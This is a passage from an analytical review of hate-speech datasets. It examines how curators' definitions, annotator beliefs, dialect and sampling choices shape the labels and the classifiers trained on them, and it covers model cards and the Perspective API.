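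A more serious gap in the survey is that Wang and colleagues did not count how many curators already publish their value judgements, a practice they recommend. They found that basic facts are often missing, and curators who omit those facts seem unlikely to have written about their values. But a curator could describe her annotators fully and never mention her own views, so we can't tell from these findings how rare reflexive documentation is.

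### Target groups, countries and laws

*The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 492 datasets from papers published up to March 2022. For 178 of them (36%), the curators identified no particular target group. Curators can also describe their data inaccurately.

Yu and colleagues examined 15 widely cited English datasets and compared the groups named in each dataset's definition with the groups that the curators took practical steps to include, for example by searching for them or labelling them. The groups matched for only three datasets. For seven, the curators named groups in the definition but had no way of recording which group a post attacked. For two, they covered more groups than they had named. In one of these, the curators set out to study hatred of immigrants, found many posts about politicians and added politicians as a target. For the remaining three,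 the curators specified no groups at either stage.

Yu and colleagues then searched the hateful posts for words associated with 11 kinds of target, such as religion, age and political affiliation. In datasets whose curators had specified targets, a single unmentioned kind of target accounted for 1% to 16% of posts. This could mislead the datasets' users. In Yu and colleagues' example, a classifier meant to detect hatred of women might instead learn to flag opposition to left-wing politics if the two often occur together in the training data.

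The word list was crude. It included "pig" as a sign of abuse about someone's body, so a post calling a police officer a pig would be counted as that kind of abuse. The researchers checked 33 matches by hand and found that 21 were correct, so some of the smaller mismatches may be search errors. They also chose the 15 datasets for convenience, so the results don't give a rate for all 492.

Readers can't check many of the datasets for such problems themselves, so the paper may be their only evidence. Yu and colleagues found that curators had made 251 of the 492 datasets available, at least on request, but 21 of those had wrong or expired links.

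Yu and colleagues recorded nothing about the curators themselves except where they worked. Researchers based in the United States helped to create 27% of the datasets, more than researchers in any other country. Affiliations are easy to collect because papers print them, but they reveal little about how the curators define hate. Yu and colleagues suggest that positionality statements could make the field more reflexive.

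*From Languages to Geographies*, by Tonneau and colleagues, reviewed 75 datasets to see which countries they represent. English became less dominant over time, but the United States and the United Kingdom remained overrepresented. Counting languages alone would miss some of this imbalance, since a post in English may come from London or Lagos. If a curator reports only the language, readers have to guess which countries' insults the dataset covers.

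A third review, *HATEPRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025), compared datasets with laws and platform rules. It examined 38 dataset papers in 20 languages and found a clear definition of hate speech in 66% of them. In 16%, the curators had checked their definition against national law, and only three papers referred to the rules of the platform their texts came from. Only one paper recommended how others should use the data.

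Rizwan and colleagues see this as a lack of alignment between research and regulation. But a definition can agree with a law that the curators never mention, and curators may have good reasons to depart from a platform's rules. Four of the 14 platforms that Rizwan and colleagues studied (Telegram, WhatsApp, TikTok and Gab) also had no strict definition of hate speech in their rules, which left curators little to follow.

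### Why the counts differ

| | Wang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Rizwan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 135 datasets, to early 2025 | 492 datasets, to March 2022 | 38 papers, 2017 to 2023 |
| Uses posts from Twitter (now X) | 52% | 55% | Over 50% |
| In English | 41% | 61% | Not stated |
| Gives a definition | 83% | Not stated | 66% |
| Describes how curators selected texts | 97% | 35% | Not stated |

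The reviews agree about Twitter, probably because a paper either names the platform or doesn't. They disagree most where the reviewers had to interpret the papers. Wang and colleagues counted any recognisable method of selection, such as a keyword search. Yu and colleagues counted only explicitly stated procedures, and may have expected more detail. The 35% could be quoted to criticise the field, or the 97% to defend it.

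The difference over definitions probably has a similar cause. Rizwan and colleagues required a clear definition of hate speech, while Wang and colleagues also accepted definitions of related subjects, such as offensive language, if the dataset covered those instead. The samples also differ, as Rizwan and colleagues favoured frequently cited papers, except in languages with few datasets, where they included most or all of them.

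Wang and colleagues found that the share of new datasets in English had stayed stable, whereas Tonneau and colleagues found a decline. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reviews' different search methods could explain the difference.

### Datasets from 2025 and 2026

Two recent datasets give much more information about their annotators than most of the 135. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) present about 128,000 Reddit comments in six languages, with the surrounding conversations. They recruited 17 annotators for a test set of just under 3,000 comments and asked them about their age, gender, country, native language, politics, religion and sexuality. They also asked how often the annotators had seen toxic language or been its target.

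Only three of the 135 datasets in the earlier survey include annotators' political leanings, although politics can affect labels more than age or gender does. Yu and colleagues cite research in which more conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

The details also let readers check other statements in the paper. Its abstract describes the test set's annotators as native speakers, but the three people who labelled the English comments were native speakers of Dutch, Persian and Russian. Anyone studying sexism in Turkish can see that all three Turkish annotators were men aged 18 to 24. As with Waseem's experts, the annotators lose some privacy, since the paper lists each person's answers and each student's degree programme.

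But these annotators labelled only about 2% of the comments. GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, labelled the rest. Schouten and colleagues also used it to help select the conversations, asking it whether a comment was hate speech without defining the term. They published their prompts, but readers can't learn much about the frame of reference behind the model's answers, which depends partly on how OpenAI trained it and can't be recorded in a table of annotator demographics.

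The paper names the curators' university and their funder (Huawei Finland), and declares that they had no competing interests. It also states that the work did not require ethical approval, without giving a reason. It calls the Dutch and English annotators experts, but doesn't say whether any of them also designed the labels.

Schouten and colleagues wanted labels that would work with many definitions of toxicity, so annotators record what a comment implies, about whom, and what its author seems to believe or want. This makes a single definition less necessary, but the labels still involve value judgements. If a comment is toxic only because of its words, such as a slur, annotators mark it as inappropriate without recording whom it attacks. Schouten and colleagues explain that this spares annotators a full annotation of comments that are "merely 'inappropriate'". This reason is practical,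 but many curators would reject the view that a slur with no further message is merely inappropriate.

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) made a different value judgement and defended it openly. They collected about 40,000 labels for 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, and women. Six people labelled each post, three from the group it mentioned and three from outside. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and for these the researchers treated the group's own members as correct. They argued that combining everyone's labels can silence the people whom hate speech targets.

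The paper reports that the 828 annotators lived in the United States and earned at least $16 an hour, and that an ethics board had classed the study as exempt. It gives two reasons for the choice of groups: they were especially likely to face online hate in North America, and enough of their members were available on Prolific, the recruitment site. Disclosing the second reason is useful because readers might otherwise assume that groups outside the dataset face less abuse.

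Suvarna and colleagues chose to trust the group's own members, and their terms assume that those members are right. They write of "missed harm" when outsiders see nothing wrong with a post that members find toxic, and "amplified harm" in the opposite case. The researchers also support this choice with an experiment. A classifier trained on members' labels was 75.2% accurate, compared with 74.9% for one trained on everyone's labels and 72.3% for one trained on outsiders' labels. However, they measured accuracy against members' labels, which favoured the first classifier, and its lead over the second amounts to about two of the 669 test posts. The case for trusting members therefore has to rest on the argument about who should decide what is toxic.

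Another choice, the cutoff for toxicity, has only a statistical justification. Annotators rated toxicity from 1 to 5, and the curators counted scores above 3 as toxic because this produced the most agreement. They did not discuss whether missing abuse would be worse than flagging a harmless post.

The main texts of *ModelCitizens* and *ToxiREX* do not describe the curators' backgrounds or explain how these led them to their categories. Waseem and Hovy's paper, *Label from Somewhere* and *QUINTA* come closer, but none explains how a curator's position shaped what counted as hate in a dataset.

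These examples come from a small number of well-known or recent papers, not a systematic search, so a fuller account may exist elsewhere. To find out how common such accounts are, researchers could check whether the curators of the 135 datasets gave a reason for including or excluding each target group, named an alternative and said where the reason came from. They would need to read the appendices and annotation guidelines as well as the papers, to avoid repeating the mistake of counting HateXplain as a dataset without a definition.

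## Do curators' judgements carry over into the trained classifier?

A curator's account of how she defined hate speech can help people understand a classifier only if her definition affected what the classifier does. To show this, researchers need to link the definition to the labels, and the labels to the classifier's output. Many studies show only one of these links, and most of those studies are about annotators. They are still relevant to curators, because curators decide which annotators to recruit, what to ask them and what to show them.

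### Choosing who labels

In Waseem's 2016 experiment, activists and crowdworkers labelled the same 6,909 tweets. The activists called 1.41% of them racist and 13.08% sexist. By majority vote, the crowdworkers called 5.80% racist and 19.00% sexist, but among the tweets they labelled unanimously, they called only 0.69% racist. For racism, then, changing the aggregation rule made a bigger difference than changing the annotators, although the unanimous set leaves out every tweet the crowdworkers disagreed on.

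Waseem measured agreement with κ (kappa), which compares how often two sets of labels match with how often they would match by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, as with Krippendorff's alpha. κ was 0.34 between the activists and the crowd's majority vote, and averaged only 0.14 between the new annotators' labels and Waseem and Hovy's original ones.

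κ can be that low even when most labels match. Suppose two people each call 50 of 1,000 tweets hateful, with only 10 in common. They agree on 920 tweets, or 92%. Two people who each picked 50 tweets at random would agree on about 90.5%, so κ is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. Hateful tweets were similarly rare among those that Waseem and Hovy had also labelled (96 of 2,876), so the κ of 0.14 depends heavily on a small number of tweets.

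Waseem then trained classifiers on each group's labels and scored them with F1, which drops when a classifier misses texts that belong under a label or includes texts that don't. With the best combination of features, the classifier trained on activists' labels scored 91.19 out of 100, and the one trained on the crowd's labels scored 83.88. Waseem concluded that systems trained on expert labels perform better.

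However, Waseem tested each classifier on labels from the same group that had labelled its training data. The higher score therefore shows that the activists' labels were easier to predict, not that they were more accurate. If annotators labelled every tweet containing "immigrant" as racist, their labels would be very easy to predict but often wrong.

The activists' labels were also easier to predict because the activists chose "neither" more often. A program that always answered "neither" would score 77.77 on the activists' labels and 70.84 on the crowd's, which are the baseline scores in Waseem's paper. That 6.9-point gap is nearly as large as the 7.3-point gap between the trained classifiers.

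The features that helped each classifier are better evidence that curators' judgements carry over. Adding an estimate of the tweeter's gender raised the score by 15.5 points over the baseline with the crowd's labels, but by only 3.5 points with the activists'. The two classifiers seem to have learned to rely on different features. Waseem did not report how often they disagreed about the same tweet, which would have been a more direct measure.

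The *ModelCitizens* experiment, described earlier, did use the same test labels for every classifier. The gap of 2.9 percentage points between the classifiers trained on group members' labels and those trained on outsiders' labels suggests that the curators' choice of annotators had a small effect on the classifiers.

### Annotators' beliefs and stereotypes

Curators who hire crowdworkers rarely know what those workers believe. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about racism, free speech, tradition and other subjects. Five of the posts were anti-Black, including a question about why there was no white history month. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these five as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.

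In a second study, which was closer to ordinary dataset work, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The association with racist beliefs appeared again. Conservative annotators were also more likely to rate posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, as racist and offensive. Annotators' race made no clear difference to how they rated those posts, so balancing annotators by race alone might not have balanced their labels.

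To look for the same pattern in a classifier, Sap and colleagues compared the annotators' ratings with scores from Google's Perspective API. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators low in them. Both correlations are weak, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The second correlation may also be lower because annotators low in racist beliefs gave nearly all these posts high ratings, leaving little variation for Perspective's scores to match. Sap and colleagues call this comparison a pilot and did not train a classifier on their annotators' labels. The study therefore provides only weak evidence that annotators' beliefs affect classifiers, despite its strong evidence that they affect labels.

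Attitudes to women have a similar effect. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) had 109 crowdworkers label tweets directed at public figures. They found that workers' politics and sexist attitudes affected how accurate they were and how much they labelled as hate. Accuracy meant agreement with labels that three of the researchers had settled on. A worker who disagreed with these curators about what is sexist would have counted as inaccurate, so the result also depends on the curators' judgements.

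*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies that tested whether annotators' stereotypes carry over into a classifier. In the first, 857 American adults rated eight groups, such as immigrants, Muslims and liberals, for warmth and competence, then labelled 56 Gab posts about those groups. Participants labelled 3% more of the posts about a group as hate for each extra point of competence they gave it on an eight-point scale. Warmth had no clear effect. The researchers chose posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the effect may be smaller for ordinary posts.

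The second study used the labels that 18 trained annotators had given to 27,665 Gab posts. Nobody had asked these annotators about their stereotypes, so the researchers used word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. They measured how close each group's name was to words for warmth and competence. Annotators disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups whose names were further from those words. They were less likely to label posts about "competent" groups as hate, whereas the untrained participants in the first study were more likely to. The researchers suggest that trained annotators do not see groups such as white people as targets of hate.

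For the third study, the researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify posts using the majority labels. They did this 100 times, each time with a different random selection of posts. The classifier made more false alarms and more misses on posts about groups that the word vectors placed further from warmth and competence.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues conclude that classifiers learn human-like stereotypes, but their third study counted a mistake whenever the classifier departed from the annotators' majority label, so a classifier that had copied the annotators' prejudices perfectly would have made no mistakes. The errors could be due to inconsistent labels, BERT's earlier training on other text, or the rarity of some groups in the data. The only direct evidence about annotators' own stereotypes comes from the first study, which trained no classifier.

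In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) tested whether a classifier can predict an annotator's labels from their background. They gave it each annotator's education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality, among other details. On a hate speech dataset, it predicted individual labels with an F1 of 0.725 (on a scale from 0 to 1). A classifier with a separate output for every annotator but no information about their backgrounds scored 0.608, and one trained on majority labels scored 0.415.

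Orlikowski and colleagues found no benefit from such details in 2023, using one of the same datasets. Zhang and Çöltekin think this was because Orlikowski's team considered one characteristic at a time and had too few labels from each annotator. The shortage of labels also weakens Zhang and Çöltekin's own comparison. Many annotators contributed only about 20 labels, so the classifier with separate outputs had little to learn from, and part of the improvement over it may be unrelated to backgrounds. The low score for majority labels is clearer evidence that a classifier trained on them is a poor guide to what individual annotators thought.

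### Dialect

Among studies that trace a pattern from labels into classifiers, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) goes furthest. It concerns African American English and examines two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. The dataset by Davidson and colleagues has about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the other has about 100,000 tweets. The researchers used a program that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English. In the Davidson dataset, this estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive".

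The curators of that dataset tried to prevent hasty judgements. According to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), they told crowdworkers to consider the whole tweet and its likely context, and not to judge it by any particular word, however offensive. Someone who read only this instruction might expect tweets in the dialect to be labelled fairly.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset. The one trained on the Davidson data wrongly labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. For the other dataset's "abusive" label, the figures were 26.0% and 4.5%. The pattern also appeared in tweets from outside the two datasets, where the Davidson classifier was about 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author identified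 as African American.

The researchers counted errors against the datasets' own labels, so the 46.3% consists of tweets that the classifier flagged but the crowdworkers had not considered offensive. Even a reader who knew everything about the crowdworkers' attitudes would therefore have underestimated how often the classifier flagged harmless tweets by Black users.

It's less clear whether the annotators or the curators caused this. The curators used a list of hateful terms to find tweets, and annotators labelled 77% of the collected tweets offensive. If Black users say some of those words to each other without offence, the search would have returned many such tweets and few others in the dialect. The classifier would then have had few harmless examples of it to learn from, even if every label was reasonable.

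Curators clearly control what annotators see next to the text, and a further experiment tested the effect of this choice. Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets. Some saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and others were asked to think about the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% among those shown the dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider race. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about three quarters of the workers were white.

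The researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the study does not show how many of the false alarms the extra information would have prevented. Their classifiers were also small neural networks typical of 2019, and the gap may be much larger or smaller in a current language model.

### Categories that share a name

The definition is the choice that belongs most clearly to curators, but researchers have mostly studied its effects by comparing existing datasets, which also differ in many other ways. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared six English datasets by averaging the word vectors of the texts in each category and measuring how far apart the averages were. Categories with the same name were not always close. The "hate speech" in the Davidson data was closer to that in a dataset about women and immigrants than to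 Waseem and Hovy's. Waseem and Hovy's "sexism" was closer to the "toxic" category in a dataset of Wikipedia comments than to another dataset's "misogyny".

These distances reflect differences in subject as well as in definition. Many of the tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset came from a search for a cooking show, so their average could be unusual regardless of how the two researchers defined sexism.

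Fortuna and colleagues also ran the Perspective API on the datasets. Its performance on "hate speech" varied widely, and was better on the Davidson tweets than on the tweets about women and immigrants or the Wikipedia comments. For "toxicity", it also did better on the Davidson tweets than on the Wikipedia comments, even though Perspective's own developers had created the Wikipedia dataset. If a shared definition mattered most, one would expect it to do better on the Wikipedia comments. The researchers mention sampling and inconsistent annotation as other possible causes, and found that Perspective did worse on categories with few examples.

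In a later, larger study of how well such classifiers work on new data, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) trained classifiers on nine datasets and tested each on the others. Classifiers trained to detect "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" text did better on other datasets than those trained to detect "hate speech". This may be because curators disagree more about hate speech, or because offensive texts often contain swear words, which are much the same across datasets.

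The researchers analysed 1,698 classifiers, including versions of BERT and simpler systems, to find out what predicts success on a new dataset. The choice of categories mattered, but so did the classifier's performance on its own dataset and the share of unfamiliar words in the new one. Two datasets with identical definitions can still contain different words if they were collected from different platforms or periods, or with different search terms.

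*Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a 2021 review, concludes that researchers had severely overestimated how well their classifiers would work on new data. A high score on a dataset's own test set shows that the classifier has learned that dataset, including its curators' choices of subject and wording.

To isolate the effect of the definition, researchers would have to label the same posts under two definitions and train a classifier on each set of labels. Ready-made datasets don't allow this comparison.

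### Definitions given to language models

Large language models make a related test much easier, because researchers can change the written definition while keeping the posts and the model the same. However, researchers give the definition directly to the model, not to annotators.

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) tested nine models released between 2023 and 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. For each model, the researchers sampled 1,000 texts from each of five datasets of tweets, news comments, gaming chat and forum posts. They asked the model to label the texts using the dataset's own definition, and then definitions written for other datasets or purposes. The table gives some of the average results.

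| Definition given to the models | Agreement with the dataset's labels | Shift in the share of texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 82.0% | Reference |
| Hate speech, from the Fox News comments | 82.6% | 7.2 points lower |
| Hate speech, from the Davidson tweets | 78.5% | 12.1 points lower |
| General toxicity | 81.1% | 8.8 points higher |
| Toxicity in gaming | 76.4% | 13.1 points higher |

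The models flagged fewer texts under the two definitions of hate speech than under the gaming definition, because the former require an attack on a group while the latter covers any disruptive behaviour. This is good evidence that a curator's written definition can change what a classifier does. On the Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the definition, while switching between models changed it by only about 5 points on average.

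The models did not follow the definitions completely. When a model had mislabelled a text without a definition, adding definitions or examples corrected the label only 34.8% of the time, and least often when the model had been very confident. Models also did better on datasets whose definitions resembled their own description of the concept, which suggests that their training had already shaped how they classify toxicity. A curator who publishes her definition still can't explain what a model learned about toxicity from its developer's data.

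Some of the uncorrected "errors" may be mistakes in the labels. If annotators strayed from their guidelines, a model that followed the guidelines exactly would be marked wrong wherever it differed from their labels. This could also help explain why the Fox News definition did slightly better on average than the datasets' own definitions.

The models' average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% under every definition, including unsuitable ones. A moderator who accidentally used the wrong policy would therefore be unlikely to notice the mistake from the confidence scores.

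The effect also differs between models. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, broke 20 published definitions into 14 elements, such as the target, the possible consequences and whether hate can be implicit. They combined the elements into new definitions, which they gave to three fairly small models. Llama 3 tended to call harmless texts hateful, and did so more often when given a definition. Mistral tended to miss hate, and a definition reduced its false alarms.

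Individual elements of the definition had fairly specific effects. Without a definition, Mistral wrongly flagged 34.8% of a group of misleading but harmless test sentences. When the definition stated that attacks on someone's personality or opinions are not hate speech, the figure fell to 23.3%, but Mistral missed more actual hate speech. A curator who adds that exception accepts this trade-off, and could explain in her documentation why she thinks it worthwhile.

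In these tests, too, a dataset's own definition was seldom the most useful one. On HateCheck, a set of invented test sentences, Llama 3 scored 84.8 with no definition and 76.7 with HateCheck's own. Melis and colleagues suspect that the sentences were in the model's training data. The models in both studies are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may follow a definition more closely or depart less from the judgements they would make without one.

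### Value judgements and other causes

Labelling error can make two classifiers behave differently even when everyone who made them has the same values. *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets* (2020) looked for similar tweets with different labels. In a dataset of about 100,000 tweets, it found 758 labelled "abusive" whose closest matches were labelled "normal". A single annotator with settled views would probably have given such similar tweets the same label, but if different people labelled them, each may have been consistent.

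In the Wikipedia comments that Fortuna and colleagues examined, "obscene" was supposed to be a type of "toxic", yet 317 comments were labelled obscene but not toxic. The annotators may have forgotten to tick a box, or they may have thought that some obscenity is harmless. Curators could find out by giving the same annotators the same comments a few weeks later. Annotators who repeat their answers are more likely to be expressing a view, since a changed answer probably comes from uncertainty or carelessness.

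Sampling noise is another possible cause. In *ModelCitizens*, the 2.9-point gap between the two classifiers amounts to about 19 of the 669 test posts. If the classifiers gave different answers on, for example, 100 posts and neither was better, each would be right on about 50 of them, and a difference of around 10 (the square root of 100) would be normal. A difference of 19 would then be suggestive but not conclusive. Training each classifier several times would also show how much its score varies by chance between runs.

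Class balance is harder to separate from values. In Waseem's experiment, a researcher could make the scores fairer by removing tweets until both groups had the same share of hateful labels, then comparing the classifiers again. However, the activists may have labelled fewer tweets as racist because they viewed racism differently, in which case the adjustment would remove part of the effect the researcher was looking for. The researcher could keep that difference visible by running both original classifiers on the same new tweets and counting how often each flags them.

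The wording of a written definition can affect a model's score even when the values don't change. Melis and colleagues' basic definition has the same elements as the one published with the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, but phrases them differently. On that dataset, Llama 3 scored 70.7 with the basic definition and 74.2 with the published one. Many of the differences between definitions with different elements were no larger than this, so researchers who want to measure the effect of a value judgement should word each definition several ways and compare the average scores.

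## Does the documentation make the classifier more transparent?

People who call a classifier transparent can mean that they know what its labels are supposed to mean, that they can predict what it will do with a new post, or that they can contest a decision it has made about them.

Suppose a platform uses a classifier trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset, and the classifier removes the post "White people can't cook". The woman who wrote it can learn from the dataset's paper that white people are out of scope as targets, so the curators would not have called her post hate. But the paper doesn't let her predict whether the classifier will remove her next joke, and the platform has no duty to restore this one just because the curators would have allowed it.

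Reflexive documentation would add the curators' reasons for the exclusion, which would make the label's intended meaning even clearer. But those reasons would help her predict the classifier's behaviour only if the classifier does what the curators intended.

### Testing classifiers against their definitions

In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana and colleagues set out a three-step procedure for finding out whether it does.

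The researchers first broke each dataset's definition into aspects, using four of the five criteria from their earlier guide. They dropped the fifth, the perpetrator's characteristics, because the data contain no information about who is speaking. They split the other four into nine items, such as dominant groups, slurs and incitement to violence, and recorded whether each definition includes, excludes or doesn't mention each item.

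In the second step, Khurana and colleagues trained a model on the dataset and tested it on HateCheck, a collection of short English sentences written to check particular abilities, such as recognising a threat or telling hate from a reply that opposes it. The version they used has 2,968 sentences, 60.7% of them hateful under HateCheck's own definition. Other curators would label some of these sentences differently, so the researchers marked which aspects each one contains and could then adjust the correct answers to the definition they were testing. They also added sentences about men and white people, whom HateCheck did not cover, and 120 sentences with swearing, threats or insults aimed at individuals. Because the sentences are simple, the researchers expected a classifier to get at least about 80% right on any aspect that its definition covers.

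The third step is to look for the cause of any failure by searching the training data for related words and checking how annotators labelled the texts that contain them.

Khurana and colleagues applied the procedure to six English datasets. They trained two fairly small language models on each dataset, five times per model. In the table, "Founta" is a version of the dataset from *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* with about 100,000 tweets.

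| Dataset | Items the definition settles (of 9) | Results on the test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamically Generated | 8 | Good on most items, but flagged attacks on white people, whom the definition excludes |
| Waseem and Hovy | 8 | Ignored the excluded groups, but called most racist sentences sexist and did badly on sexism |
| Measuring Hate Speech Corpus | 6 | Good on incitement to violence; missed much of the hate against groups, including men, whom the definition covers |
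| Davidson | 3 | Good on incitement to violence; average on hatred and group insults |
| Founta | 3 | Average on hatred and group insults, with many false alarms |
| HateXplain | 2 | Missed most hate, whether or not the definition mentions it |

The middle column roughly measures how well a reader can know what the label is supposed to mean, but it is a poor guide to the results. The definitions of the first two datasets settle the same number of items, but only the first dataset produced classifiers that mostly followed its definition. This was hard to predict from the classifiers' scores on their own datasets' test sets, which were reasonable to high.

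Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look. The Waseem and Hovy classifiers correctly did not flag attacks on men, white people, gay people and disabled people. But they also labelled most attacks on women "neither", so they may have missed attacks on the excluded groups because they detect little of this kind of hate. A test of an exclusion is informative only if the classifier can detect the same insult when it targets a group that the definition includes.

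The curators' decision to put offensive or abusive texts in a separate class, as HateXplain, Davidson and Founta all do, explains part of the failures. When Khurana and colleagues removed that class and retrained the classifiers, accuracy rose on most aspects. To predict how a HateXplain classifier will treat insults to a group, a reader therefore needs to know about this class as well as the definition of hate.

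### Why the classifiers departed from the definitions

The search for causes is most informative for the Dynamically Generated dataset. The word "white" appears in 1,140 of its training texts, and 746 of those are labelled "hate". Many of the texts that mention white people claim that white people are superior. The curators could reasonably label such claims as hate against everyone else, but a classifier trained on them may learn to treat the word "white" itself as a sign of hate. If so, the classifier could break the curators' own rule even if they followed it in every label, and a user could not learn this from even a candid account of their reasons.

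The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus has a different problem, which is inconsistent labels. Its definition of hate includes dominant groups, but Khurana and colleagues found one text calling men trash that was labelled "hate" and two that were not. Of the 528 training texts that mention men, 120 (23%) count as hate, close to the 26% in the whole dataset. Classifiers trained on this corpus also missed hate against other groups, so the inconsistent labels can explain only part of their failure on men.

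In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, 0.8% of the training texts mention "trans", and only two of those have the label "sexist". A classifier could hardly learn to recognise abuse of transgender people from two examples. The word "black" appears in 64 texts, of which 11 are labelled racist. Someone who knew that the curators had searched for a cooking show and for terms about Islam could have predicted these gaps. Someone who had read only the eleven criteria, which refer to "a minority" without naming any, could not. For predicting behaviour, then, the record of how curators collected their texts can be more useful than the definition. (Counting abuse of transgender people as sexism was Khurana and colleagues' reading, since the criteria don't settle it.)

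Khurana and colleagues found no tendency for classifiers to work best on other datasets with similar definitions, although we would expect one if definitions determined behaviour. Classifiers trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset did best on all the others, recognising about 90% of the hate in the Davidson data and 95% in HateXplain, although those definitions have little in common with its own. This comparison counted only hateful texts, so false alarms would not lower a classifier's score. The Dynamically Generated dataset is also 54% hate. Classifiers retrained on a version with far less hate did significantly worse on other datasets, so the proportion of hate in the training data probably matters more here than the definition.

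### How far the results reach

The six datasets are all in English, and the models have only 110 and 125 million parameters. Khurana and colleagues could use the annotation guidelines of just one dataset, so for the other five they may have marked items as unmentioned even though annotators had read about them. Their keyword searches found plausible causes but did not prove them. To test the explanation for "white", someone could remove the texts about white superiority, retrain the classifier and see whether it still flags insults to white people.

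A larger doubt is that a classifier trained on tweets may fail on HateCheck because the test sentences are unlike tweets, rather than because it missed an aspect of the definition. The Dynamically Generated dataset has an advantage on HateCheck because its annotators also wrote texts to challenge classifiers, and some of the same researchers worked on both projects. In 2026, *To Jev or Not?* found a similar pattern with another small model, which scored 0.845 on HateCheck (on a scale from 0 to 1) when trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset, 0.334 when trained on HateXplain, and 0.273 when trained on the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus.

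Even so, a platform would be unwise to rely on a classifier that misses simple, explicit hate, whatever the reason. Real posts are often harder to classify, and Khurana and colleagues warn that their test leaves out implicit and borderline cases. Good results on HateCheck are therefore necessary but not sufficient for trusting a classifier.

A behavioural test can't replace the definition, because it measures how closely a classifier meets the standard set out in the documentation. Flagging an attack on white people is an error for the Dynamically Generated classifiers but correct for the HateXplain ones, and a user can't tell which without knowing what the curators decided. Curators could publish a classifier's accuracy on matching test sentences beside each decision about a target group. This would take little extra work, since the enriched HateCheck is public and each of Khurana and colleagues'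 experiments took at most two hours on an ordinary graphics card.

### From dataset papers to model cards

People who download a trained classifier may never open the paper about its training data. They are more likely to see a model card, a one- or two-page document that accompanies a model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers use these cards to describe a model's intended uses, its training data and its performance for different groups of people. They left details about annotators and the instructions they received to the dataset's own documentation, such as a data statement, which developers could attach.

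"Model Cards for Model Reporting" uses the toxicity classifier in Google's Perspective API as one of its two worked examples. According to its model card, the classifier is meant for supporting human moderators, not for fully automated moderation. The training data are "proprietary" and include comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, which crowdworkers labelled as toxic or not. A toxic comment is a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

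Beyond that definition, the card contains almost nothing about the value judgements behind the labels. It doesn't explain why leaving a discussion is the right test, or who "you" are. A remark about immigrants might make an immigrant leave a discussion while everyone else stays. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of the tool's use in 241 papers, also cites evidence against the assumption that toxic comments drive people away. In one experiment, people whose feeds had been cleared of toxic content spent less time on social media.

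The annotators worked from a looser definition of toxicity than the published one. Under the published definition, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to make people leave. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the annotation scheme let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either condition. For example, "The referee is a clown", posted under a football report, is rude but unlikely to make anyone leave, so an annotator who followed the scheme could label it toxic even though it doesn't meet the definition on the card. A user who relied on the card would therefore have misunderstood what the label meant, however well the model had learned it.

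The card is more helpful in describing how the classifier behaves. Mitchell and colleagues included results for the first and fifth versions on artificial sentences that differ only in the identity they mention. The first did badly on sentences with "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", and the fifth did much better. Anyone choosing a filter for a gay community's forum would learn more from those results than from the definition.

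Such results apply only to the version that developers tested. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, retrained the classifier without publishing a list of changes or letting users stay on a fixed version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that used a later version to rescore a well-known set of prompts for testing language models. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, with about 10,000 changing from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changing from non-toxic to toxic.

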